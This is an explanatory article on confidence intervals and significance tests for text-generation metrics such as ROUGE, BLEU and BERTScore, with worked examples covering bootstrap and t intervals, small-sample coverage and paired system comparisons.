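# Confidence intervals and significance tests for text-generation metrics

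## What text-generation metrics compute, and why a score is an estimate

A text-generation metric is a formula that compares a machine-written text with a reference text and returns a number, called a score. A person usually writes the reference for the same input. The model or pipeline that produces the machine-written text, such as a translation program or a news summarizer, is called a system. An input and one or more references make up a test item. Researchers collect a few dozen to several thousand items into a test set, run each system on all of them, and rank the systems by their scores.

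ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore are widely used to evaluate generated text. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) extracted the evaluation methods from 3,334 text-generation papers published between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and 81.5% of those on machine translation used BLEU. The share of papers using language models as judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, but researchers kept using the older metrics as well. *References Matter* (2025) reports that 79% of recent summarization papers use ROUGE and 44% use BERTScore. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviewed 113 medical studies and found that 74 used ROUGE, 60 used BLEU and 20 used BERTScore.

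### ROUGE

ROUGE and BLEU both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. A unigram is a single word and a bigram is a pair of neighbouring words. Precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in unigrams between the output and the reference, and ROUGE-2 measures the overlap in bigrams. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-L precision is the length of that list divided by the number of words in the output, and recall is the same length divided by the number of words in the reference.

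For example, the reference "the patient was discharged home" has five words and four bigrams, and the output "the patient went home" has four words and three bigrams.

| Metric | What the texts share | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | the, patient, home | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 | the patient | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | the … patient … home | 3/4 | 3/5 | 0.67 |

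ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L agree here because the shared words come in the same order. *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), the paper that introduced the metric, gives an example where they differ. The outputs "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" share the same three words and the same single bigram with the reference "police killed the gunman", so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 give them equal scores. ROUGE-L gives 0.75 to the output with the right meaning and 0.5 to the reversed one.

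Lin defined ROUGE-N as recall alone, but many papers now report F1, so "ROUGE-1" for the discharge example could mean 0.60 or 0.67. When an item has several references, some researchers take the best match and others take the mean. Two papers can therefore report different ROUGE scores for the same outputs for reasons unrelated to chance.

### BLEU

*BLEU* (Papineni et al., 2002) presents a translation metric based on precision. Plain precision can give a bad translation a perfect score. The output "the the the the the the the" has a unigram precision of 7/7 against "The cat is on the mat", since every word occurs in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a word matches at most as many times as it occurs in any single reference. This lowers the precision in the example to 2/7.

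The next step sets BLEU apart. For each n from 1 to 4, BLEU adds up the clipped matches over every output in the test set and divides by the total number of n-grams in all those outputs. The result is one pooled precision pₙ for the whole test set, and the score is their geometric mean times a correction for length:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty. Without it a system could translate only the fragments it was sure of and keep a high precision; the two-word output "of the" can have perfect precision against a reference of eighteen words. Let c be the total length of all outputs and r the total length of the references (where an item has several, the one closest in length to the output). Then

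BP = 1 if c > r, and BP = e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

Papineni and colleagues computed BLEU's brevity penalty over the whole corpus because computing it for each sentence would penalize small length differences in short sentences too heavily.

BLEU can give a single sentence a score of zero even when it shares most of its words with the reference. In the discharge example p₁ is 3/4 and p₂ is 1/3, but the two texts share no run of three or four words, so p₃ and p₄ are zero and the product is zero. Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test corpus of reasonable size. They also warned against comparing scores computed with different numbers of references. The same human translator scored 0.3468 against four references and 0.2571 against two.

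### BERTScore

Exact matching gives no credit for "went" in place of "was discharged", even though it is a fair substitute. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore et al., 2019) replaced exact matches with graded ones. A language model such as BERT turns each word (strictly, each word piece) into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. For example, "discharged" has different vectors in a hospital letter and in a sentence about a battery. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way.

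BERTScore then pairs each word with the most similar word on the other side. The matching is "greedy" because several words may share a partner. For a reference with words x₁ … xₘ and an output with words y₁ … yₖ:

recall = (1/m) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/k) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

F1 is computed from precision and recall as before. Suppose, with invented similarities, that "the", "patient" and "home" match their counterparts at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, "went" and "discharged" match each other at 0.80, and "was" is closest to "went", at 0.75. Precision is the mean of the first four numbers, 0.925, and recall is the mean of all five, 0.89. F1 is 0.91, compared with 0.67 for ROUGE-1.

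BERTScore values fall in a narrow band near the top of the scale, so the higher number does not mean a more favourable assessment of the output. *References Matter* cautions that ten points of BERTScore may mark a much larger improvement than ten points of ROUGE-1. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled score that is easier to read, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for a million pairs of unrelated sentences. Rescaling preserves rankings but changes the size of every gap, so a paper should state whether it was used. A paper should also state whether it used the optional weighting that counts rare words more heavily. The weights come from the references in the test set, so each item's score depends slightly on the other items.

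### Averages and pooled counts

ROUGE and BERTScore are per-item metrics, meaning that each test item gets its own score and the system's score is the average. BLEU is a corpus-level metric, computed from counts pooled over the whole test set.

A test set of two items shows the difference. One is the discharge sentence, and the other is a ten-word report sentence that the system reproduces perfectly. The average ROUGE-1 is (0.67 + 1)/2, or 0.83. For BLEU, the pooled precisions are 13/14, 10/12, 8/10 and 7/8, the outputs have 14 words against 15 in the references, and the score is 0.80. Averaging the BLEU scores of the two sentences would give (0 + 1)/2 = 0.50. Pooling gives the longer sentence more weight and adds its matches to the short sentence's zero counts, so those zeros no longer produce a zero score.

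### A test set is a sample

A reported score is exact in the sense that anyone who reruns the metric with the same settings, outputs and references will get the same number. But people almost always choose a system for how well it will handle new texts. For example, a hospital that tests a report-generating system on 200 reports from March wants to know how well it will do in April.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" of questions. The system has a true average score over that population, usually written μ, and its score on the test set estimates μ. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for comparing language models, describes scores the same way and adds that researchers have mostly treated the estimate as if it were the true score.

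In *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (2004), Koehn measured how much such estimates vary. His Spanish–English translation system scored 28.9 BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 100) on an unusually large test set of 30,000 sentences. When he split the test set into 100 samples of 300 sentences, each spread across the corpus, the same system's scores ranged from 27 to 31. With blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, they ranged from 21 to 37, because neighbouring sentences share a topic and a style and tend to be easy or hard together. His Portuguese–English system scored 27.4 on the full set, 1.5 points lower, so one system's scores on small samples varied by more than the gap between two systems whose ranking was clear.

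The population that a test set represents is partly hypothetical. A test set of news articles can represent similar news articles, but not contracts, however many articles it contains. Adding test items also does not show how closely a metric follows the judgment of human readers.

### Standard errors and confidence intervals

The standard error is the standard deviation that a score would show over repeated test sets of the same size. Koehn could look at the spread directly because he had 30,000 sentences to cut up. Everyone else has to infer it from one test set, and for an average there is a textbook formula:

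standard error = s / √n

The standard error of a mean score is s/√n, where n is the number of items and s is the standard deviation of the per-item scores. If a system averages 0.41 ROUGE-L on 400 discharge letters, and the scores of single letters have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error is 0.15/20, or 0.0075. Halving the standard error would take 1,600 letters.

For right-or-wrong scores, the formula simplifies to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers. Miller points out that the technical report for Meta's Llama 3 models mistakenly used this version for fractional scores too. ROUGE and BERTScore are also fractional, and in the discharge example the simplified formula would give 0.025, more than three times the correct figure.

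The textbook formula works because the variance of an average of n independent scores is the variance of one score divided by n. Koehn rejects this method for BLEU because a BLEU score is not an average of per-item scores, and as the two-sentence example showed, averaging sentence-level substitutes gives a different number. Papineni and colleagues had earlier worked around this by scoring blocks of sentences. Two of their systems scored 0.0829 and 0.0930 on 500 sentences, and they asked whether another random 500 would put the two in the same order. They split the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences, computed BLEU on each block, and treated the 20 results as a sample. The paired t-statistic, the mean difference divided by its standard error, was 3.4, where 1.7 would have been enough for significance by their criterion. This method leaves only 20 observations, and BLEU on 25 sentences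 is not quite the same quantity as BLEU on 500. Koehn instead used the bootstrap, which resamples whole test sets from the existing one and recomputes the metric on each.

A 95% confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For an average over many independent items, the usual method is

score ± 1.96 × standard error

which for the discharge letters gives 0.395 to 0.425. The share of repeated samples in which a method does capture the true value is its coverage. A method can carry the label "95%" and have a coverage of 80%, for instance because the items were not independent.

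### Null hypotheses, p-values and errors

An interval describes one score or one difference. A significance test measures how well the data fit a claim about the population, called the null hypothesis. When someone compares two systems, the null hypothesis is usually that they would have the same score over the whole population of texts. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, insist on a fuller definition, in which the null hypothesis *and every other assumption behind the test* are true. Those assumptions include that the sampling was random and that nobody picked this result for publication because its p-value was small.

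By convention researchers call a difference significant when p is at or below 0.05. Two kinds of mistake are then possible:

- A Type I error is declaring a difference when there is none. The threshold of 0.05 is meant to hold these to 5% of the cases in which the null hypothesis is true.
- Missing a difference that exists is a Type II error. Power is the probability of avoiding it, i.e. the probability that a test detects a true difference of a given size.

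Power depends heavily on the size of the test set. Koehn's Spanish and Portuguese systems were 1.5 BLEU points apart on the full 30,000 sentences. When he compared them on many smaller samples, his test found the Spanish system better in 33% of samples of 100 sentences, 60% of samples of 300, 84% of samples of 600 and all samples of 3,000. For a pair only 0.5 points apart, the test detected the difference in just 30% of samples of 3,000 sentences. A non-significant result on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that two systems are equal.

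### Two common misreadings

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the two systems are equal, so it cannot be the probability that they are. Many readers nevertheless take p = 0.03 to mean a 3% chance of no real difference. That chance also depends on how plausible a difference was before the test. Suppose a team tests 100 changes to its system, of which 90 do nothing and 10 help, with a threshold of 0.05 and a power of 50%. It should expect 4.5 significant results from the useless changes and 5 from the useful ones, so nearly half of its significant findings would be false even though every test was run correctly.

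The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the method captures the true value over many test sets. It is often misread as the probability that a particular interval, say 0.395 to 0.425, contains the true value, but once an interval is computed, the value is either in it or not. Koehn's paper also words it this way, although his methods do not depend on it. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows the difference with a deliberately silly method. Two numbers are drawn from a population, and the interval is all real numbers if the first is larger and empty otherwise. The interval contains the true mean half the time, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who sees the resulting interval knows whether it contains the mean. Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals in the 1930s, considered whether the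 probability could be attached to a particular interval and wrote that the answer was "obviously in the negative".

Greenland and colleagues calculate that if a second team scores the same system on a fresh sample of the same size, its score has about an 83% chance of landing inside the first team's 95% interval. Expecting a 95% chance is a related mistake, because the second score has sampling error of its own.

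Training does not seem to eliminate these misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found both in every kind of group, including statisticians. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% rejected all six. That figure may somewhat understate their understanding, since other researchers have criticized the questionnaire's design, but later studies with different questions also found high error rates.

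The second misreading does little harm when the test has several hundred independent items and there were no strong expectations about the score. A probability statement about the true score needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior distribution, an explicit assumption about which scores were plausible before the test. In this case the calculation gives nearly the same range as the usual formula, so someone who misreads the interval will seldom make a wrong decision because of it. The misreading does more harm when the published result was selected from several. A team that tries twenty prompts on one test set and publishes the interval for the best of them has probably picked a prompt that was lucky as well as good. The 95% no longer applies to that interval, even though the formula is the same.

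## Putting an interval on one system's score

### Normal and t intervals

Suppose a system summarizes 50 documents with a mean ROUGE-L of 0.42 and a standard deviation of 0.15 across documents. The standard error is 0.15/√50, or 0.021, so the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, runs from about 0.38 to 0.46. Narrowing the interval to ±0.01 would require about 860 documents.

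The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. It applies because, by the central limit theorem, the average of independent scores follows a bell curve more closely as the number of scores grows, even if the individual scores do not.

The formula treats the standard deviation as known, although it is estimated from the same 50 documents. If their scores are unusually alike, the interval is too narrow. The t interval allows for this by using a larger factor from Student's t-distribution, which is 2.26 for 10 items, 2.01 for 50 and 1.98 for 100. With 50 documents, the two intervals are the same to two decimals. With only 10 documents and the same mean and standard deviation, the normal interval would be 0.33 to 0.51 and the t interval 0.31 to 0.53.

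How many items the central limit theorem needs depends on how skewed the scores are, meaning how much longer one tail of their distribution is than the other. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls the common rule of 30 "imprecise and inadequate". One of his examples is 1,664 repair times from the telephone company Verizon, most of them short and a few very long. A correct 95% interval lies entirely below the true average in 2.5% of samples and entirely above it in another 2.5%. For data like these, the t interval lay entirely below it in about 3.5% of samples. For an exponential distribution, a standard example of a long right tail, Hesterberg calculates that the t interval needs at least 5,000 observations to bring the error rate on each side between 2.25% and 2.75%. This is a strict standard, because an interval that misses too often on one side usually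 misses less often on the other, so the total can stay near 5%.

ROUGE-L scores that cluster around 0.42 are much less skewed than repair times. ROUGE-2 scores on a hard task can be skewed more like repair times, with most outputs scoring near zero and a few nearly copying the reference.

### The bootstrap for an averaged metric

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. Ideally one would collect thousands of new test sets, score the system on each and look at the spread. The bootstrap draws these test sets from the existing one instead:

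1. Score each of the n outputs once and keep the scores.
2. Draw n items at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some items come up several times and others not at all. With 50 items, a draw contains about 32 different ones on average.
3. Average the scores of the drawn items, counting an item twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. The standard deviation of the 10,000 averages is the bootstrap standard error. For a 95% interval, sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

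The system does not have to generate anything again, and for ROUGE the metric does not have to run again either, so the whole procedure takes seconds. (BERTScore with the optional rare-word weighting is a small exception, because the weights depend on which references are in the set.)

For a plain average, the bootstrap adds little. In the example with 50 documents, it would give the same standard error as the formula, 0.021. It is useful for scores whose standard error has no simple formula, such as BLEU.

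### The bootstrap for BLEU

BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set, so step 3 must recompute the score from totals instead of averaging sentence scores. For each sentence, the program stores the number of clipped matches and the number of n-grams for n = 1 to 4, along with the output and reference lengths. On every draw, it sums these over the drawn sentences, computes the four precisions and the brevity penalty from the sums, and combines them into a new BLEU score.

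The two-sentence test set from the previous section is small enough to work through by hand. It consisted of the discharge sentence, with no matching run of three or four words, and a ten-word sentence that the system reproduced perfectly. There are four equally likely draws:

| Drawn sentences | BLEU from pooled counts | Average of sentence-level BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| discharge, discharge | 0 | 0 |
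| discharge, perfect | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| perfect, discharge | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| perfect, perfect | 1 | 1 |

A program that resampled sentence-level BLEU scores and averaged them would therefore produce an interval around 0.50, for a system whose BLEU is 0.80.

In the example, one draw in four scores zero because it contains no four-word match. Hesterberg warns that the bootstrap may work poorly when a result depends on a small number of observations. This can happen with BLEU on a few dozen short sentences, where a handful of matches may decide the four-word precision. The problem mostly goes away with several hundred sentences of ordinary length.

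### Percentile and BCa intervals

Cutting off 2.5% of the bootstrap scores at each end gives the 95% percentile interval. It is easy to compute and explain, and it works the same way for ROUGE, BERTScore and BLEU. Because it follows the shape of the bootstrap distribution, it can extend further on one side of the score than the other, whereas normal and t intervals are always symmetric.

When scores are skewed, however, the percentile interval does not extend far enough on the side of the long tail. Suppose most outputs score low and a few score very high. If a test set contains too few of the high scores, its average and standard deviation are both too low, and so is the standard error. An interval then has to extend many of these small standard errors above the average to include the true value. In one of Hesterberg's examples, a correct 90% interval extends 1.13 standard errors below the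 observed average and 2.75 above it. The percentile interval extends 1.43 below and 1.81 above, and the normal interval extends 1.64 on both sides.

The bias-corrected and accelerated interval, or BCa, tries to correct this by cutting at different percentiles. It uses two numbers computed from the data:

- The bias correction, z₀, depends on the share of bootstrap scores at or below the observed score. If the share is exactly half, z₀ is 0.
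- The acceleration, a, measures how the standard error changes with the true score. The program estimates it by leaving out one item at a time and recomputing the score. For an average, a is the skewness of the item scores divided by 6√n.

With Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below x, the two percentiles are

lower = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ − 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ − 1.96)))

upper = Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + 1.96) / (1 − a(z₀ + 1.96)))

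If z₀ and a are both 0, BCa uses the ordinary 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. For 50 scores with a moderate skewness of 0.85, a is 0.02, and z₀ is likely to be about the same. BCa then uses the 3.2nd and 98.1st percentiles, which moves both ends of the interval slightly upwards, towards the long tail.

The accuracy of the BCa correction depends on the sample. Fifty items give only a rough estimate of skewness, and if they include none of the rare high scores, BCa cannot correct for that tail.

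### More draws do not make up for few items

A bootstrap interval changes a little each time the program runs because the draws are random. More draws reduce this simulation error, but they don't reduce the variation that would come from collecting different test items.

In Hesterberg's Verizon data, the simulation error is much smaller than the sampling error. For 23 customers of competing companies, the average repair took 16.7 hours, and 10,000 draws gave a 95% interval of 10.1 to 25.4 hours. The simulation error was about 0.07 hours in the lower endpoint and 0.14 in the upper. A million draws would reduce those errors to a tenth of their size, but the interval would still be about 15 hours wide.

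The bootstrap distribution also centres on the observed score, not the true one. If the 50 documents in a test set happen to be easy, all 10,000 resamples will consist of easy documents. Hesterberg therefore stresses that the bootstrap measures an estimate's accuracy but does not improve it.

The number of draws still matters for a reproducible result. Bradley Efron, who invented the bootstrap, suggested in 1993 that 1,000 draws were enough for confidence intervals. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, on the grounds that computing is now cheap and that two people with the same data should get the same answer. He derives a still higher figure from the error in a simulated percentage. To have a 95% chance that the cut-off meant to be at 2.5% really lies between 2.25% and 2.75%, the number of draws r must satisfy

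1.96 × √(0.025 × 0.975 / r) ≤ 0.0025

which gives r of about 15,000.

Changing the size of each draw can help with planning. A team with 100 translated sentences can draw 200 at a time to estimate how wide a BLEU interval would be with 200 sentences. It should not report that interval for its current test set, which has only 100.

### Koehn's test of the bootstrap on BLEU

The bootstrap relies on the assumption that sampling from the test set is a good substitute for sampling from the population. Koehn stated this assumption for BLEU in 2004 and tested it. A few earlier translation papers mentioned the bootstrap but did not describe how they used it.

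Koehn needed several translation systems and a good estimate of each one's true score for his experiments. He trained the same translation method on different language pairs from Europarl, a collection of parallel texts in 11 European languages, always translating into English. The test sentences were aligned across all 11 languages, so every system was scored against the same English references. He chose this design because comparing different settings of one system would have involved many arbitrary choices. The systems he reports ranged from 28.9 BLEU for Spanish to 20.2 for Finnish.

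Koehn treated the Spanish system's score on all 30,000 sentences, 28.9, as its true score. Official evaluations at the time used only 1,000 to 2,000 sentences. He then computed a percentile interval, using 1,000 draws, from each of the 100 spread-out test sets of 300 sentences described in the previous section. The interval was 26.5 to 30.7 for the first test set and 27.5 to 33.0 for the second. Of the 100 intervals, 97 contained the full-set score.

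This is good evidence that the bootstrap works for BLEU at this size, but the figure of 97% is itself an estimate. A result of 97 out of 100 is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from about 91% to 99%. It also comes from a single system, and from test sets that Koehn had deliberately spread across the corpus. On his blocks of consecutive sentences, where the scores varied much more, intervals only four to six points wide would often have missed 28.9. (What to draw as a unit when neighbouring texts resemble each other is the subject of a later section.)

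### Pass/fail scores on small test sets

Many test sets are smaller than Koehn's 300 sentences, especially when experts must write or check the references. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the example of CUAD, a data set of 510 contracts that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of $2 million. They accept that the normal formula works for thousands of items but argue that, below a few hundred, its error bars are usually much too small.

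Most of their evidence comes from simulated pass/fail scores. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 test sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer questions, and the bootstrap also did poorly.

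If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, and the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval, since every resample consists of 20 correct answers.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives:

- The Wilson interval considers every possible true pass rate and keeps those for which the observed share is no more than 1.96 standard errors away. It computes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed share, so it does not shrink to zero. For 20 out of 20 it gives 84% to 100%.
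- A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution, here one in which all pass rates are equally plausible, and updates it with the results. For 20 out of 20 it gives 84% to 99.9%.

Neither method applies directly to ROUGE or BERTScore, because the methods calculate the spread of the scores from their average, as the pass/fail standard error formula does. For the 50 summaries with an average ROUGE-L of 0.42, the Wilson formula would give an interval of 0.29 to 0.56, about three times the correct width.

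The figure of 92.5% does not apply to the ROUGE-L example either. For a given average, pass/fail scores have the largest standard deviation that scores between 0 and 1 can have. With an average of 0.42, it would be 0.49, compared with 0.15 for the ROUGE-L scores. The distribution of the average also becomes bell-shaped at a much smaller sample size when scores cluster around the middle of the scale than when they are nearly all zeros or nearly all ones.

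Another of their simulations is more relevant to BLEU because it tests a classifier's F1 score, which is a ratio of counts pooled over the test set. (ROUGE F1, by contrast, is computed for each item and then averaged.) Bootstrap intervals for the pooled F1 were also too narrow on small test sets, while Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage. BLEU is computed from pooled counts too, so its bootstrap intervals may also be too narrow when there are few sentences. The comparison is inexact because each sentence adds dozens of n-grams to BLEU, while each item in the simulation added a single count.

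### ROUGE and other continuous scores on small test sets

Continuous scores need their own simulations, which Arawjo (2026) provides in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The paper introduces evalstats, a Python package that chooses an interval method based on the data type and number of items. To set its defaults, Arawjo simulated test sets from 12 pass rates and 14 distributions of continuous scores between 0 and 1. Some distributions were deliberately difficult, such as one in which 70% of the scores are zero.

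He also used real results, drawing small subsets from language models' outputs on large benchmarks and treating the full-benchmark average as the true value, much as Koehn had done. The continuous scores in this part included ROUGE-L on two news summarization benchmarks and BLEU for individual answers to questions. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true average.

| Scores | Interval | 15 items | 50 items | 100 items |
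|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, simulated | Normal | 69.1% | 87.5% | 91.3% |
| Pass/fail, simulated | Percentile bootstrap | 69.4% | 87.8% | 91.4% |
| Pass/fail, simulated | BCa bootstrap | 67.8% | 87.9% | 92.9% |
| Pass/fail, simulated | Wilson | 95.6% | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Continuous, simulated | t | 87.9% | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| Continuous, simulated | Percentile bootstrap | 86.2% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
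| Continuous, simulated | BCa bootstrap | 87.4% | 93.4% | 94.7% |
| Continuous, simulated | Logit-t | 95.4% | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Continuous, real | t | 93.4% | 94.8% | 96.6% |
| Continuous, real | Percentile bootstrap | 91.6% | 94.5% | 96.4% |
| Continuous, real | BCa bootstrap | 92.2% | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Continuous, real | Logit-t | 95.9% | 95.9% | 97.0% |

The very low figures are for pass/fail scores, and many of them occur because passes are rare. At a true pass rate of 2%, about three out of four 15-item test sets contain no passes, and on those sets the normal and bootstrap intervals shrink to a single point at zero.

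The shortfall in coverage is smaller for continuous scores, and slight on real data. With 50 items, the percentile interval contained the true average 94.5% of the time. This figure is an average over several benchmarks, so coverage for a particular metric and task may be lower. In the worst simulated case with continuous scores, the percentile interval contained the true average only 37% of the time and the t interval 38%.

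Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. His figures clearly support this advice for pass/fail scores, but they suggest that the choice of method matters little for an average ROUGE-L on 50 or more documents, unless the scores are very skewed.

For continuous scores, he recommends the logit-t interval, whose coverage never fell below 90% in the simulations. It is a t interval computed on the log-odds scale, ln(m/(1 − m)). The usual method is to divide the standard error by m(1 − m), multiply by the t factor, add the result to and subtract it from the log-odds, and convert the two endpoints back into scores. The interval stays between 0 and 1 and reaches further towards the middle of the scale, where the long tail lies when scores cluster near an end.

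For the 50 summaries, the t and logit-t intervals are both 0.38 to 0.46. But suppose 15 outputs average 0.05 ROUGE-2 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The t interval is then 0.01 to 0.09, and the logit-t interval is 0.02 to 0.12. If the true average were 0.10, only the logit-t interval would contain it.

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow even when the scores are not skewed. For an average over n items, the bootstrap standard error is √((n − 1)/n) times the usual one, and the percentile interval, unlike the t interval, does not allow for uncertainty in the standard deviation. Hesterberg calculates the combined effect for normally distributed scores. With 10 items, the percentile interval misses 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, so its coverage is about 90%. With 20 items it misses 3.6% of the time on each side, and with 80 items 2.8%. He calls the common practice of using the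 bootstrap for small samples and classical formulas for large ones "backward".

*Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) reports results that appear to conflict with Arawjo's. In 1,000 simulated data sets of 50 values each, coverage was 88.7% for the t interval, 91.2% for the percentile interval and 94.3% for BCa. With 1,000 values per data set, all three were between 94% and 95.1%. The simulation used only the log-normal distribution, which is skewed and has no upper limit, whereas ROUGE cannot exceed 1. Arawjo's results cover many more distributions and include real ROUGE-L scores, so they are the better guide here. In both papers, all the methods give similar results once there are enough items.

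For an averaged metric with fewer than about 100 items, a t or logit-t interval is the safer choice. With several hundred independent items, the normal, t and bootstrap intervals nearly coincide. The logit-t method is designed for averages and does not apply to BLEU. The bootstrap is the practical option for BLEU, but its interval is probably too narrow with fewer than 100 sentences. None of these methods accounts for the variation between runs when a system writes a different text each time.

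### What common software reports

Lin's original ROUGE program, written in Perl, prints a 95% confidence interval next to every average. Many researchers now use Python versions instead, and one of the best known is Google's. Its package description, *rouge-score 0.1.2*, states that the package is meant to reproduce the Perl script's results and lists bootstrap resampling for confidence intervals as a feature. For each metric, the package returns low, mid and high values, which are the 2.5th, 50th and 97.5th percentiles of the bootstrap averages.

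Many people call Google's package through another program, which can omit the interval from its output. By default, the ROUGE function in Hugging Face's widely used evaluate library runs Google's bootstrap but returns only the middle F1 value for each metric, discarding the low and high values. An older version of the function returned all three. The Python library string2string, also built on Google's package, lets the user choose between low, mid and high, and returns the middle value by default.

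The middle value is the median of the bootstrap averages, so it can differ slightly from the system's average score and can change slightly when the program runs again on the same outputs. With 1,000 draws and a standard error of 0.021, the typical change is a little under 0.001. Two papers could therefore report ROUGE scores that differ in the third decimal for identical outputs.

Users of the Hugging Face function can recover the interval by setting `use_aggregator` to False. The function then returns the F1 score of every item, from which users can compute the mean, the standard deviation and any of the intervals above. Saving these scores is also useful for comparing the system with a second one, which requires the scores item by item.

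Packages for evaluation statistics report intervals by default, but they use different methods. *evalci* uses the Wilson interval or the wider Clopper–Pearson interval for pass/fail scores, and a percentile or BCa bootstrap for continuous ones. It can also resample whole groups of related items. Its developer checked the bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated data sets, which is enough to catch a programming error but too few to distinguish 93% coverage from 95%. Arawjo's *evalstats* uses the Wilson interval for pass/fail scores and logit-t for continuous ones, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The two packages would therefore give somewhat different intervals for 30 ROUGE-L scores, so a paper that reports an interval should also name the method and the number of items.

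## Testing the difference between two systems

Suppose two systems summarize the same 100 documents. System A averages 0.42 ROUGE-L and system B averages 0.40, and each system's per-document scores have a standard deviation of 0.15. Both averages have a standard error of 0.015, so the 95% intervals are 0.391 to 0.449 for A and 0.371 to 0.429 for B. Whether the gap of 0.02 is more than noise depends on how strongly the two systems' scores correlate across documents, which neither interval measures.

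### Why pairing matters

A paired comparison uses the difference between the two systems on each document. An unpaired comparison treats the two sets of scores as if they came from separate test sets. For one document, let a be A's score minus A's average, and b be B's score minus B's average. The difference between the systems on that document then departs from the average difference by a − b, and

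(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging over all documents turns the squares into variances and the product ab into the covariance, which measures how strongly the two sets of scores vary together:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. If both standard deviations equal s, the standard error of the gap on n documents is

s × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

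For the 100 documents, this gives very different results depending on the correlation:

| | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.3 | Unpaired (correlation taken as 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.067 | 0.177 | 0.212 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.0067 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| 95% interval for the gap | 0.007 to 0.033 | −0.015 to 0.055 | −0.022 to 0.062 |
| p-value | 0.003 | 0.26 | 0.35 |

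With a correlation of 0.9 between the two systems' document scores, the gap is clearly significant. Most of the variation in the scores comes from differences in document difficulty, which affect both systems alike and so cancel when one system's scores are subtracted from the other's. With a correlation of 0.3, much less of the variation cancels, and the same gap is far from significant.

The two separate intervals are the same in both cases, and they overlap, so overlap does not show whether the gap is significant. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars by eye among the common practices that do not answer which system is best. If two 95% normal intervals do not overlap, however, the gap is significant, because its standard error can never exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors. But this criterion is very strict. In the example, the gap would have to exceed 0.059, and even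 an unpaired test would then give a p-value below 0.006.

The standard error for a paired comparison is the standard deviation of the document-by-document score differences divided by √n, so there is no need to estimate the correlation.

### How strongly systems' scores correlate

Yeh (2000), in *More accurate tests for the statistical significance of result differences*, measured the correlation between two systems' results on the task of finding grammatical relations, such as subjects and objects, in a test set with 748 of them. He compared two different techniques on ten subsets of the relations. Nine of the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.53, and one was close to zero. In 40 comparisons between variants of a single technique, all the correlations were positive, and 37 were 0.50 or higher.

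If two systems' scores have a correlation of 0.38, the median for the two techniques, ignoring it makes the standard error of the difference between the systems 1.27 times too large. At a correlation of 0.80, the standard error is 2.24 times too large. The error is worst when a team compares a system with a modified version of itself, which is also when the difference is likely to be small.

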